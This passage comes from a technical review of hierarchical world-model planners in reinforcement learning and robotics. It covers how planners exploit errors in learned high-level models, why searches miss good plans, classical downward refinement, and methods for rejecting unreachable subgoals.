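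This comparison assumes the same error spread s everywhere, which is unlikely. The high-level model was trained only on macro-actions that encode real movements, and it can be far less accurate on macro-actions that lie between or beyond those. If 32 of the 256 skill plans are unlike anything in the training data and have an error spread of 4s, the ceiling for those 32 alone is about 10.5s, higher than the 7.4s for the flat planner's trillion plans. A few unfamiliar options can thus cancel the benefit of a much smaller search space.

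Most of a continuous space can be unfamiliar. If the training examples fill a circle, they cover 79% of the smallest square around it. A ball fills only 31% of its box in four dimensions and 1.6% in eight. HWM limits its macro-actions to a box of this kind, with four dimensions for the robot arm and eight for the mazes. These percentages show how much room a search has to leave the data, not how often HWM does so, because real training examples don't form a perfect ball and HWM starts its search near their centre. A sequence of two familiar macro-actions may also be unfamiliar.

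Experiments confirm that a compact search space doesn't prevent exploitation by itself. Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024), in *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, encountered exploitation at the abstract level even though the actions were low-dimensional. Caselli and colleagues improved their planner by keeping its search close to recorded macro-actions.

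### When the search misses good plans

A large search space can also make a planner miss good plans, as Jia and colleagues found on Push-T. Gao and colleagues tested this by giving a flat planner the true environment dynamics in place of its learned predictor. They kept the same encoder, cost function (distance to the goal), and CEM budget of 300 samples and 30 rounds, and ran 600 episodes per task.

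| Task | Learned predictor | True dynamics | Learned predictor, search started from a demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 87.7% | 85.5% | 98.2% |
| Cube | 66.2% | 76.8% | 88.3% |

Even with the true dynamics, which left no prediction errors to exploit, the planner failed in 87 episodes of Two-Room and 139 of Cube. In 86 of the Two-Room failures and 127 of the Cube failures, none of the candidate plans recorded at either planning step would have reached the goal. When a recorded set did contain working plans, the cost function almost always ranked one of them first.

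Gao and colleagues conclude that the search was the bottleneck, not the predictor. The cost function may also have contributed. In recorded sets that contained any working plans, about 93% to 95% of the plans worked on average. This suggests that the sets were recorded late in the search, after the candidates had become similar. By then, the search would have dropped any early working plan that the cost function ranked poorly.

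They also proved a limit on blind search. Suppose a plan consists of m numbers between 0 and 1, and it succeeds only if it lies within a distance ε of a hidden target placed at random. The planner learns only whether each attempt succeeds. After n attempts and one final choice, its chance of success is at most

(n + 1) · c_m · ε^m,

where c_m is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions. With 9,000 attempts and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 0.04% for m = 8. For m = 4 the formula gives a number above 1, so it imposes no limit at all. Halving the number of dimensions can therefore turn a nearly hopeless search into a feasible one, as long as the smaller space still contains a solution. Real costs usually give some guidance before the planner finds a working plan, so actual searches can do much better than this worst case.

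Hierarchy could raise success in the same way, simply by making good plans easier to find. HWM's smaller search may have helped it for this reason.

The last column of the table shows that a flat planner can get a similar benefit. IMWM, Gao and colleagues' method, finds the demonstration with the most similar start and goal among 3,000 and begins its search from that demonstration's actions. This change alone raised success more than perfect dynamics did, without shorter rollouts or subgoals. It may also have kept the planner closer to its training data, so better search and less exploitation could both have contributed.

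The full method adds a second network that scores how well a chunk of actions fits the start and goal, which raised success to 99.2% on Two-Room and 94.7% on Cube. It still led when both planners had twice as many rounds of search. But a poor starting point can lower success. On Reacher, where a jointed arm has to touch a target, starting from a demonstration reduced success from 83.2% to 64.8% when the planner used only the world model's cost. IMWM therefore checks whether the retrieved actions look reliable before it plans, and on Reacher it used the ordinary search instead.

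## Experiments in which the planner exploits the high-level model

Two groups have tested directly for exploitation at the high level. Both compared a high-level model's predictions for recorded actions with its predictions for actions that the planner or agent had chosen. In both studies, the predictions were adequate for the recorded actions but wrong for the chosen ones. The systems otherwise have little in common. In the earlier study, agents learn inside a stack of world models while they keep collecting new data. In the later one, CEM searches over macro-actions, using models trained on a fixed set of recordings.

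### Agents trained inside a stack of models

Schiewer and colleagues trained two world models that work at different timescales. The lower model predicts a single step, while the upper model predicts eight steps in one jump, or four in a running task that needs quick reactions. An upper-level agent learns from imagined rollouts to maximize reward. When it picks a macro-action, the upper model predicts the state at the end of the jump, and that state becomes the goal for a lower-level agent.

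The upper model is trained on recordings cut into equal chunks. Each chunk's reward is the average reward of its steps, and a chunk counts as the end of an episode if any of its steps ended one. An autoencoder compresses the primitive actions in the chunk into a macro-action. In a task with two numbers per action, for example, it can turn the 16 numbers of an eight-step chunk into four. None of this depends on how skilled the low-level agent is. If it did, the same high-level choice would lead to different results as the low-level agent improved, and the upper agent would be trying to learn results that kept changing.

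The hierarchy didn't beat a flat agent in any of the four tasks, each tested with three training runs per setting. In Nav2d, where a dot crosses an empty square to reach a target zone, the two performed equally well by the end of training if the macro-actions had four or eight numbers, though the flat agent learned faster. They also performed about equally well in PointMaze, where a ball rolls through a maze. The hierarchy did slightly worse at Reacher and clearly worse at HalfCheetah, the running task.

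The upper model seemed sound when Schiewer and colleagues checked it on recordings from Nav2d. Its errors were low while it received real observations and rose steadily once it ran on its own predictions. This is ordinary compounding error, and it affected the lower model too.

### Hovering at the edge of the target

The exploitation appeared in a modified version of Nav2d. In the original, each step carries a penalty of 0.01 and the episode ends when the dot enters the target zone. Schiewer and colleagues added a reward of 1 for entering. The hierarchical agent then had notably more trouble with the task. It moved straight to the zone, but then jittered around the edge for a few steps or moved away again.

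In the imagined rollouts, the upper agent sometimes collected positive rewards at several steps without the episode ending. This can't happen in the real task, where the episode ends when the agent gets the reward. The model has to learn two borders around the zone, one where the reward begins and one where the episode ends. Schiewer and colleagues propose that the learned borders don't quite coincide, so in some places the model predicts a reward but no ending. If the model predicted half the proper reward and a 10% chance of the episode ending with each jump at such a place, an agent that stayed there could expect to make ten jumps. Ignoring discounting, its expected total reward would be five times the reward for entering the zone.

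Jittering alone would be weak evidence of exploitation, because Schiewer and colleagues had also seen low-level agents jitter around their goals for an unrelated reason. Nothing in those agents' training ended a rollout when they arrived. As stronger evidence, they counted the imagined rollouts with more than one step of positive reward. The share of such rollouts fell during the flat agent's training and settled at a low level after 15,000 to 20,000 real steps, but they remained much more common for the upper agent. The flat agent's random exploration ended shortly before its share levelled off, so it may have improved partly because it was trying fewer unusual actions.

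To separate the effect of the model from that of the agent, Schiewer and colleagues recorded a hand-written optimal policy approaching the zone from all sides, which gave dense data around the border. They then ran each model from these recordings, once with the recorded actions and once with the actions of the agent trained in that model. In the lower model, the areas where it predicted reward and the end of an episode overlapped correctly in both cases. In the upper model, they overlapped correctly only with the recorded macro-actions. With the agent's macro-actions, the model predicted rewards in places where it did not predict that the episode would end.

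Since the model and the starting points were the same, the difference must come from the choice of macro-actions. Exploitation explains this better than the possibility that the upper model goes wrong on any unfamiliar macro-action. Random mistakes would be as likely to lower the agent's reward as to raise it, but these mistakes favoured the agent, and the real behaviour matched them. A run with random macro-actions would have helped to rule out the other explanation.

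The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. Schiewer and colleagues measured how far imagined states were from a library of familiar ones. In the lower model, the agent's actions led about as far from the library as recorded actions did, except in HalfCheetah. In the upper model, they led further than recorded actions in every task except PointMaze. An agent has to reach unfamiliar states to exploit the model, but reaching them doesn't prove exploitation. The agents were also trained with a bonus for states where the model had recently changed, which could have drawn them towards unfamiliar states even if there was no error to exploit.

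### Why new data repairs the low level more readily

Like Director, these agents keep collecting data and can learn from their failed attempts. The new data corrects the low-level model because the recorded actions are the ones the agents chose.

At the high level, the action the agent chooses can differ from the action the model is trained on. Suppose the upper agent picks a macro-action with the code 0.9, which the model wrongly predicts will stop the dot in the profitable strip. The low-level agent makes eight moves to try to reach the predicted state. When Schiewer and colleagues prepare this experience for training, the autoencoder compresses those eight moves into a new code, which might be 0.4. The upper model then learns what follows from 0.4. Its prediction for 0.9 changes only if learning carries over from nearby codes, so the agent can find the same error again in its next imagined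 rollout.

This explanation is a hypothesis, since Schiewer and colleagues did not measure how often the two codes differ, but it fits the contrast between the levels. They could instead have stored the chosen code with the state the agent actually reached. The model would then have learned that 0.9 doesn't work, but its predictions would have depended on the low-level agent's current skill, which keeps changing as it trains. They wanted to avoid that dependence. The model in SPlaTES does have it, so when a skill falls short of its predicted outcome, the prediction is corrected.

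### Tasks in which exploitation did no harm

An error in the model is harmful only if the task makes it worth exploiting. In the original Nav2d the agent receives only penalties, which stop when the episode ends, so it would gain nothing by hovering at the edge. In PointMaze the episode continues after the ball reaches its target and the agent can keep collecting reward there, so the real task already allows what the faulty model would predict. Even if the episode ended at the target, the agent would struggle to stop a rolling ball inside a narrow strip.

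These are the two tasks in which the hierarchy kept up with the flat agent. Schiewer and colleagues strongly suspect exploitation in the two tasks where it fell behind, but the rewards in those tasks are too complicated to show it in the same way. The weaker result on HalfCheetah has another likely explanation. The hierarchical agent learned to move each leg but often failed to coordinate them, and a high level that decides only every four steps is poorly suited to a task that depends on timing. The direct evidence of harm therefore comes from one simple task, which Schiewer and colleagues had modified to make the effect visible.

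Schiewer and colleagues considered two remedies. One was to replace the continuous codes with a fixed list of macro-actions, found by grouping similar chunks of movement. Every macro-action on the list corresponds to movements that occurred, so the agent can't choose one with no real counterpart, and new data can eventually correct every prediction. Agents with such lists generally performed poorly. Schiewer and colleagues think the grouping was too coarse. If one macro-action stands for many different movements, its outcome varies in ways the model can't predict.

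The other remedy was to add a little noise to each code during training, so that the upper model learns to predict the same result for neighbouring codes. This smooths out errors for codes close to real macro-actions but not for codes far from all of them, and too much noise makes the model worse. Schiewer and colleagues used a version of this method in their experiments, so the agent apparently learned to hover despite the noise.

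### Hi-LeWM: a hierarchy added to a flat planner

Caselli and colleagues began with LeWorldModel, whose flat planner already worked over short distances, and froze all 18 million of its parameters. They added a high-level model and an action encoder with a combined 12.5 million parameters. The resulting planner, Hi-LeWM, searches over macro-actions of 32 numbers each and passes the first predicted state to the flat planner as a subgoal.

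The main tests used Push-T, with goals taken 25, 50 or 75 steps further along a recorded demonstration. "Free search" in the table means ordinary CEM over macro-actions. "Search near recordings" is the remedy that Caselli and colleagues developed. A planner with a fixed list chooses its subgoals once, at the start of the episode.

| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
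| Hierarchy, free search | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Hierarchy, free search, fixed list | 90.7% | 42.0% | 15.3% |
| Hierarchy, search near recordings | 88.7% | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| Hierarchy, search near recordings, fixed list | 70.7% | 64.0% | 22.0% |

With free search and regular replanning, the hierarchical planner did worse than the flat planner at every distance. A lack of search can't explain this, because at 50 steps the high level scored 60,000 candidates per search and the low level 27,000, compared with 9,000 for the flat planner.

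Planning ahead contributed little to the good result at 25 steps, because the best setting there used a high-level plan of just one jump. The subgoal is then the predicted end of the plan, and since the planner searches for the end closest to the goal, the subgoal tends to be close to the goal itself. The low level therefore works almost as it did without a hierarchy. With a plan of two jumps and otherwise the same settings, success fell to 28.0%. Exploitation may not fully explain the drop, because a planner that always allows two jumps may keep aiming for a halfway point when the goal is already near. The planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (HWM) shortens its high-level plan as the episode goes on, down to a single jump on Push-T.

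Caselli and colleagues next tested whether the low level could reach good subgoals. At a distance of 50 steps, they replaced the predicted subgoals with *oracle subgoals*, which are the encodings of states that the demonstration passed through. Success rose to 73.3%, well above both the free search and the flat planner. The frozen low level could therefore reach most suitable subgoals, but the high level was failing to supply them. The oracle had an unfair advantage because its subgoals came from a demonstration that led to the goal, so a planner should not be expected to match it just by having an accurate model.

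### A plan that looks right only at its end

The clearest sign of exploitation comes from the forecast test, in which Caselli and colleagues compared recorded and CEM-chosen macro-actions at a distance of 50 steps. The figures are squared latent-space distances from the demonstration's states.

| Source of the macro-actions | Error after the first jump | Error after the second jump |
|---|---|---|
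| Demonstration | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| CEM | 0.347 | 0.011 |

The error compounds with the demonstration's macro-actions but falls to almost zero with the ones CEM chooses. Accumulated error can't explain this drop, because a second prediction that starts from a bad first one would not be expected to be so accurate.

CEM's search objective is only the distance between the last predicted state and the goal, which is presumably also the state that the second column measures against. If so, the 0.011 is the quantity that CEM was minimising and does not measure the model's accuracy. In reality, the demonstration's movements reach the goal exactly, so no other plan can end closer to it. Yet the model predicts that the demonstration ends 0.216 from the goal and that CEM's plan ends 0.011 from it, about a twentieth of the distance. Only the model's errors can explain why it predicts a better result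 for CEM's plan than for one that is known to work.

The search ended with an excellent predicted score, which also suggests exploitation rather than a failure to find good plans. A failed search would have ended with a poor predicted score. Missing good plans was the main problem for the flat planners that Jia and colleagues and Gao and colleagues studied.

The damage comes from the first jump, because only the first predicted state goes to the low level and nothing in the search requires that state to be sensible. Looking at the subgoals can help check whether CEM had merely found another good route. Caselli and colleagues trained a separate network to turn latent states back into pictures. CEM's subgoals came out blurred, with the block poorly localised, and did not match reachable positions. Predictions made from recorded macro-actions came out nearly as sharp as real states, so the high-level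 model doesn't blur everything. However, the picture network had never seen states like CEM's and might draw an unusual but valid state badly.

Executing CEM's macro-actions would settle the question, but Hi-LeWM cannot turn a macro-action back into movements, and some of the codes that CEM finds may not correspond to any movement. The available evidence is indirect, namely that the low level did much better with oracle subgoals than with generated ones, and also did better when the search stayed closer to real data.

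### Keeping the search near recorded macro-actions

For their remedy, Caselli and colleagues encoded many stretches of the training recordings and stored the resulting sequences of macro-actions in a bank. Each candidate plan is then

ξ = ξ_bank + λε,

where ξ_bank is a random sequence from the bank, ε is a random adjustment and λ sets its size. In every round, CEM draws new sequences from the bank and scores the adjusted plans. It refits only the distribution of ε, so it learns which small changes help and has less freedom to wander off into codes that no recording produced. One candidate in each round is a sequence from the bank with no adjustment.

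With regular replanning, this raised the best success rate on Push-T from 38.7% to 48.7% at 50 steps and from 15.3% to 32.7% at 75. The subgoals also looked sharper. At 50 steps, the change closed most of the gap with the flat planner, which reached 52.7%, but the hierarchy still did worse. At 75 steps, the hierarchy beat the flat planner by 14.7 percentage points.

These are the best results from a series of settings, averaged over three seeds with 50 episodes each, so the optimizer's curse inflates them. If the 150 episodes behind each figure are independent, a success rate of about 33% has a standard error of about 4 points, and the best of seven equally good settings would look about 5 points too good. The flat planner had at most three settings per distance, so selection inflated its results less. Selection alone doesn't explain the hierarchy's lead of 14.7 points. But the hierarchy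 also had many times the search budget, and the comparison doesn't show how the flat planner would have done with the same budget.

Comparing the two kinds of search setting by setting avoids selecting only the best settings. On Push-T, search constrained to stay near recordings had a higher success rate than free search in 16 of 23 settings, including seven of the eight at the longest distance. On Cube, constrained search had a lower success rate in 16 of 23 settings, 15 of which involved plans with more than one jump. Caselli and colleagues report that the constrained planner is competitive on Cube. This is true of its best settings, but free search also did well on Cube. At 75 steps, free search succeeded 66.7% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the flat planner, and adding the constraint raised the success rate by only 2.6 points.

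Free search on Cube therefore either exploited the model little or did so without much harm. The constraint also has a drawback, because it draws sequences from the whole bank without regard to the current scene, and useful sequences of two or three jumps may be rare among them. A search that stays near recorded behaviour can miss a good plan that no recording resembles, and on Cube this loss seems to have outweighed the protection against exploitation.

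### Committing to a list of subgoals

Replanning can do harm if the search exploits the model. Each new search is another chance to pick a bad subgoal, and the low level may have to change direction before it reaches the previous one. Caselli and colleagues therefore tried running the high-level search only once, at the start. The planner stores the predicted states as a list of subgoals and moves to the next after a fixed time. The low level still observes and replans on the way to each subgoal.

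At 50 steps, with the search constrained to stay near recordings, the fixed list of subgoals gave 64.0% success, 11.3 points above the flat planner and 9.3 below the oracle. Replanning with the same settings gave only 34.7%. At 75 steps, replanning did better, with 32.7% success against 22.0% for the fixed list. The longer plan probably contains larger errors, and a planner that has committed to it can't correct them. At 25 steps, the best hierarchical planner used a fixed list and an unconstrained search, and adding the constraint lowered its success by 20 points.

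With fixed lists, drawing whole sequences from the bank gave better results than drawing each macro-action separately. Separate draws use only recorded macro-actions but can combine them in ways that never occurred in the recordings. The difference suggests that how well the data cover a plan depends on the order of its macro-actions as well as on the macro-actions themselves.

No setting did well at all three distances. The setting that gave 32.7% at 75 steps gave 34.7% at 50, far below the flat planner. An engineer would have to know roughly how far away the goal was before deciding whether the planner should commit to its subgoals. Caselli and colleagues don't present either mode as a general solution.

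### Discrete codes and smaller macro-actions

Caselli and colleagues also tried limiting the planner to a fixed set of macro-actions, the remedy that had failed for Schiewer and colleagues. They trained versions of Hi-LeWM in which the encoder replaces each macro-action with the nearest entry in a learned list of 16 or 128 codes. They also trained a second network to reconstruct the original movements from the code, so that each code would keep some information about them.

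| Macro-actions | Best success at 50 steps | Best success at 75 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, 32 numbers | 46% | 20% |
| Continuous, 32 numbers, evenly spaced waypoints | 42% | 20% |
| Continuous, 8 numbers, evenly spaced waypoints | 42% | 20% |
| 16 codes | 38% | 20% |
| 128 codes | 44% | 34% |

The list of 128 codes helped only at the longest distance. The shorter list didn't help, probably because it grouped too many different movements together, as the grouping by Schiewer and colleagues may also have done. The gain from 20% to 34% is promising but uncertain. The percentages are all even numbers, as they would be if each came from a single run of 50 episodes, and the gain would then be seven episodes. The versions with codes also trained for 50 passes through the data, while the others trained for at most 15.

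Discrete codes protect Hi-LeWM less than they would protect an agent that keeps learning from its failures. The planner can't invent a code, but it can use a code in a situation where it never appears in the recordings, or combine codes in a new order.

Reducing the macro-actions from 32 numbers to eight made no difference here, although the ball-in-a-box calculation suggests it should. In 32 dimensions the ball fills about one part in 10¹⁵ of its box, far less than in eight. Real macro-actions don't fill a ball evenly, and CEM may have enough empty space to find errors in with either size.

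Macro-action size did matter in other experiments. In Nav2d, the hierarchical agent performed worse when the macro-actions had too many numbers. On the Franka arm, *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* reports a best size of four. Smaller macro-actions gave better subgoals even though they made the high-level model's predictions blurrier and less accurate. Larger ones allowed subgoals that were harder for the low level to reach, because the arm might first have to move away from them. The paper attributes this to the low level's limits, not to exploitation.

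### Larger models and other safeguards

The results for Hi-LeWM come from a compact model, mostly on one simulated task, and HWM did much better on Push-T with a model three times the size. Caselli and colleagues therefore warn against reading their findings as a general limit on hierarchy. But HWM also limits its macro-actions, which gives it a version of the safeguard that free search in Hi-LeWM lacked. Running HWM's larger model without those limits would show how much of its success depends on them.

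The size of HWM's lead has also varied between laboratories and evidently depends on the details of the set-up. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested HWM on a different image-based version of Push-T and measured 96%, 46% and 14% at the three distances. The last two figures are far below HWM's original ones. The flat planner also scored below its original results, with 16% at 50 steps and 0% at 75, so this version of the task was probably harder. HWM still had a clear advantage.

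Zhou and colleagues treat exploitation as a hazard to design against. Their own planner, ID-WM, has no macro-actions. Its high-level model is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic sample, in this case a state that the agent could reach within 25 steps. CEM searches over the noise for a chain of such states that leads to the goal. In principle, every noise vector yields a plausible state. In practice, a free search can favour unusual noise that produces impossible transitions, so the planner adds a penalty,

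average of max(0, |zᵢ| − τ)^p,

where zᵢ is one number in the noise vector, τ is the largest size that goes unpunished and p sets how steeply the penalty rises. Like HWM's clipping, it looks at each number separately, so it has the same gap.

ID-WM reached 90%, 60% and 50% in the same image-based test. It used the flat planner's world model at the low level, so its gain over the flat planner comes from the added hierarchy. Its lead over HWM is harder to interpret because the two differ in the whole design of the high level as well as in the safeguard. The forecast test also has no direct counterpart for ID-WM, since recordings contain states and actions but no noise vectors to compare with the planner's choices.

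Another option is to keep the search unchanged and replace the subgoals it produces. In *GEMS* (2026), a generator proposes each subgoal, but the low-level search can use a stored state as its target instead of the generated one. Because some agent has been in the stored state, it can't be a blurry artifact of the model, although it may still be unreachable from the robot's current state.

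## Unreachable subgoals and ways to reject them

A subgoal can accurately depict a real state and still be useless, because the robot can't reach that state from where it is. This problem is older than learned world models. In classical planning, where people write the rules of the environment by hand, the question is whether every abstract plan has a concrete version.

### The downward refinement property

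A classical hierarchical planner solves a simplified version of the problem and then fills in the details. Planners in the style of ABSTRIPS, a planner from the 1970s, simplify the problem by dropping some *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before an action is possible. They later refine the abstract plan by inserting actions that make the dropped preconditions true. Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, asked when this refinement always works. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever the concrete problem has a solution, the planner can refine every abstract solution into a concrete one, so it never has to go back and look for another abstract solution.

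Suppose a robot has to take a large box from a workshop to a storeroom. A narrow door joins the two rooms, and a longer route leads through a hall with wide doors. If the abstract level ignores only whether doors are open, and the robot can open all of them, the property holds, because the planner can insert "open the door" wherever it is needed. If the abstract level ignores whether the box fits, the shortest abstract plan goes through the narrow door, and no added action can get the box through it. The robot could still take the box through the hall, but this abstract plan doesn't lead to that route.

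Bacchus and Yang found conditions on the written rules that guarantee the property and that a program can check quickly. But they considered the property a strong requirement that real hierarchies seldom meet, so *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* calculates what happens when a hierarchy lacks it. In their model, each abstract plan has B possible refinements at the next level down, and any given plan is refinable with probability p.

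If p is 1 and the steps between abstract actions are easy and independent, the work can grow in proportion to the length of the solution, while the work of a flat search grows exponentially. If p is between 1/B and 1, the work rises by a further factor of roughly (pB)ⁿ for n levels. With B = 10 refinements per plan and p = 0.5, each extra level multiplies the work by about five. Intermediate values of p require the most work because many plans fail, often only after the planner has refined them through several levels. If p is below 1/B, bad plans fail early enough to add little work, but few hierarchies fall in this range because B is usually large.

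In experiments with ABSTRIPS and a related planner, Bacchus and Yang found that abstraction made the search more efficient only when most abstract plans could be refined, and otherwise sometimes slowed the planner down. *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning* also lists backtracking between levels as a typical reason abstraction can slow a search.

A learned abstraction has no such guarantee, and no written rules we could use to check for one. A classical planner that hits a dead end loses computing time, whereas a robot with a learned high-level model may set off for the subgoal and discover the mistake only when it fails to arrive. The chance of failure also isn't a fixed p, because the search favours plans that look short. A plan can look short because it is impossible, as in the example, where the shortest plan is the one that can't be refined.

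### Impossible states and cut-off states

*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) studies planners in which a learned generator proposes the subgoals. Some of these subgoals are unreachable. Zhao and colleagues call a subgoal permanently infeasible if it can't occur anywhere in the environment, and temporarily infeasible if it can occur but the agent can't reach it from its current state.

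They built a grid game to study both problems. The agent moves one square at a time across a field with deadly lava, collects a sword and a shield, and then fights a monster. If it approaches the monster without both items, the episode ends. It can't drop items.

A subgoal can be unreachable because the state is impossible, such as a picture of the grid with no agent in it. It can also be a valid state that the agent can no longer reach, such as a picture of the agent without the sword after it has picked the sword up. In one example, an agent that already held both items planned to reach the monster through a state in which it held neither.

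Cut-off states are easy to overlook because the states themselves look valid, so a check of the subgoal alone will accept them. To reject them, the planner has to compare the subgoal with the current state.

### Estimating the time to reach a subgoal

Zhao and colleagues doubt that anyone can train a generator that never proposes infeasible states. They leave the generator as it is and add an *evaluator*, a small network that learns by observing the agent. For a state s and a subgoal g, it estimates D(s, g), the number of steps the agent's policy needs to get from s to g. After each step from s to s′, the evaluator makes the update

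D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g).

The value D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ satisfies the subgoal and infinite if the episode ends at s′ without reaching it.

If the subgoal is reachable, some sequences of steps reach a distance of 0, which ties the estimates to real distances. No sequence does this for an unreachable subgoal, so if the evaluator wrongly puts a cut-off state three steps away from everywhere the agent can go, the next update raises the estimate to four, and later updates keep raising it.

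The evaluator actually learns a probability for each possible number of steps. In the experiments it has 16 bins, and the last one holds everything from 16 steps upwards, including "never". The chance of reaching the subgoal within τ steps is the sum of the first τ bins:

P(D ≤ τ) = P(D = 1) + … + P(D = τ).

One evaluator can therefore serve planners with different time limits of up to 15 steps. It can't distinguish between a state that is 20 steps away and one that is impossible to reach, but a low level with only 15 steps would fail to reach either. A subgoal that stands for a set of states is feasible if the agent can reach at least one of them.

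### Why achieved goals are not enough

The update rule works only for subgoals that appear in training. Agents that learn to reach goals usually train with hindsight relabelling, which uses only states the agent has reached as goals. This is an efficient way to learn about reachable goals, but the evaluator never trains on impossible ones. The common version also pairs each state only with later states from the same episode, so the evaluator never learns that the agent can't go back to a time before it had the sword. For both kinds of subgoal, the network's estimate is extrapolated from similar-looking subgoals, and training longer on the same kind of data won't correct it.

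Zhao and colleagues therefore mix subgoals from three sources.

| Source of the subgoal | Share of training | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Another state in the same episode | 50% | Learning distances to nearby states |
| A state from a different episode of the same task | 25% | Recognising cut-off states and judging long distances |
| A fresh proposal from the generator | 25% | Recognising impossible states |

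Suppose the agent picked up the shield first in one episode and the sword first in another. Pairing a state where it has only the sword with a state where it has only the shield gives the evaluator an example of a real state that the agent cannot reach from the first. Half of the training still pairs states from the same episode, because a planner depends most on accurate estimates for nearby, reachable subgoals.

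### Skipper, LEAP and Dyna with an evaluator

Zhao and colleagues trained each agent on 50 grids for 1.5 million steps and repeated the training 20 times. They then tested the planners on new grids, some with less lava than the training grids and some with more. The tests were also harder because the agent always started far from the monster with neither item, whereas in training it could start almost anywhere. They report the results as learning curves and give few exact figures for the gains.

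The first planner, Skipper, takes a set of candidate states from the generator and treats them as points on a map. It estimates the rewards and discounts for travelling between each pair, calculates the best route and directs the low-level policy to the first point. In the sword-and-shield game, about 3% of the candidates were impossible states and about 5% were cut-off states. With the evaluator, Skipper's estimates for both kinds of state were more accurate, and it chose them as subgoals significantly less often and did better on the new grids.

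LEAP, the planner from *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, is more vulnerable than Skipper. It uses CEM to find a single chain of subgoals from the current state to the goal. If one subgoal doesn't exist, the estimated distances to and from it are meaningless, and the rest of the plan depends on them. Skipper can choose a path that avoids a bad subgoal, but LEAP's chain has no alternatives. If 8% of candidates were infeasible and LEAP picked at random, 22% of chains with three subgoals would contain at least one infeasible subgoal, as would 60% of chains with eleven.

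The search can make this worse. LEAP scores a chain of subgoals by its weakest link, where the policy is likely to end up furthest from the next subgoal. If a wall separates the agent from its goal, a real route has to go round it, and some links may be too long to complete in time. An image of the agent inside the wall may seem close to both sides, so a chain through it could score better than any real route.

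LEAP failed the sword-and-shield game so often on 12 by 12 grids that Zhao and colleagues found the results hard to analyse, so they used 8 by 8 grids instead, with at most three subgoals. The evaluator reduced the share of infeasible subgoals in LEAP's chains and improved its performance on new grids. The improvement was much larger in a simpler game where the agent starts with both items. Cut-off states don't arise in that game, so the only infeasible subgoals the generator proposes are impossible states.

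The third agent, Dyna, has no subgoals. It trains its value estimates partly on next states generated by a one-step model. The evaluator cancelled an update if it estimated that the agent had less than a 5% chance of reaching the generated state in one step. This made Dyna's value estimates more accurate and improved its performance, so the check can also help an agent without subgoals.

Rejecting bad subgoals probably doesn't explain all of these gains, because the extra training pairs also improve the estimates for good subgoals. Cut-off states are a major difficulty in the sword-and-shield game, yet LEAP did best there with a mixture that contained no states from other episodes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this mixture taught LEAP more about reachable subgoals. Skipper's results are more consistent with gains from rejecting bad subgoals, since it did best with states from other episodes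 in the sword-and-shield game and with the generator's proposals in the simpler game.

All of these experiments used grids, a limitation Zhao (2025) acknowledges in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. On a grid, a program can check whether the agent has reached the exact subgoal state. A robot with continuous joint angles will almost never match a subgoal exactly, so its designers have to decide how close is close enough. Zhao and colleagues built a closeness rule for DreamerV2, a flat agent that learns from images, but lacked the computing power to test it fully.

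### When the evaluator is wrong

The evaluator adds little computation per subgoal, although the generator also has to run during training. The larger risk is that a planner can exploit the evaluator's errors too, because the evaluator is itself a learned model.

Suppose a planner compares 512 candidate subgoals, 8% of them are infeasible, and the evaluator rejects 95% of the infeasible ones. On average, it will remove 39 of the 41 infeasible candidates, leaving two among 471 feasible ones. If either of the two seems to offer a shortcut, the planner will choose it. Most plans can therefore still include an infeasible subgoal if false shortcuts are common among the evaluator's mistakes.

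Training the evaluator on the generator's own proposals reduces this risk, because they are the kind of subgoal it will have to score. But most of these proposals are typical, while the search selects those with unusually good scores. Adding the subgoals that the search selected to the training data would address this mismatch more directly.

The opposite mistake is to reject a reachable subgoal. The planner may then take a detour or choose a riskier subgoal. If it rejects every candidate, it has to generate more or explore at random. These mistakes are likely early in training, because the evaluator measures what the current policy can reach, and a better policy might reach more.

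### LEAP's penalty for unlikely subgoals

LEAP already had safeguards of its own. Its subgoals are images, and three images of 64 by 64 pixels contain more than 10,000 numbers, most combinations of which look like noise. LEAP therefore searches over the short codes of a *variational autoencoder*, an autoencoder whose training pushes the codes of real images towards a standard bell curve. For a chain of codes z₁, …, z_K, LEAP minimises

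(largest shortfall on any link) − λ · [log p(z₁) + … + log p(z_K)].

The shortfall is a learned estimate of how far the policy will still be from the next subgoal when its time runs out. The function p is the density of the bell curve, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Apart from a constant, −log p(z) is half the squared length of the code, so the penalty grows as a code moves away from the centre. Because the penalty depends on all the numbers together, it also applies to a code in which every number is moderately large, which HWM's separate limits can allow.

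In one experiment, the agent had to get around a U-shaped wall. Without this protection, when the planner searched over pixels instead of codes, it performed much worse and its subgoals were not valid images of the environment. *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* attributes this to the planner exploiting the value function, the network that estimates the shortfall.

The penalty takes little compute and worked for a wide range of λ. It catches many impossible states but not cut-off ones, because an image's likelihood doesn't depend on where the agent is. Only the shortfall estimate can reject a cut-off state, and it is reliable only for goals like those it was trained on. The penalty can also discourage a rare state that the agent needs to pass through. Since the bell curve only approximates the codes of real images, a code near the centre may still produce an impossible image, and a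 search that finds such a code can use it with almost no penalty.

Long chains of subgoals can still work. In another of LEAP's original tests, a simulated four-legged robot had to get round a long wall, and only LEAP succeeded, using a chain of eleven subgoals. Unlike the new grids, this test didn't require LEAP to cope with a new layout.

### Planning over states the agent has visited

A planner can avoid impossible states by choosing its subgoals from states the agent has already visited. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) introduced one such planner, SoRB. Each stored observation is a point in a graph. A learned value function estimates the number of steps between each pair of points, and SoRB deletes every link above a maximum length. It then finds the shortest path to the goal and gives the policy the first point on that path as its subgoal.

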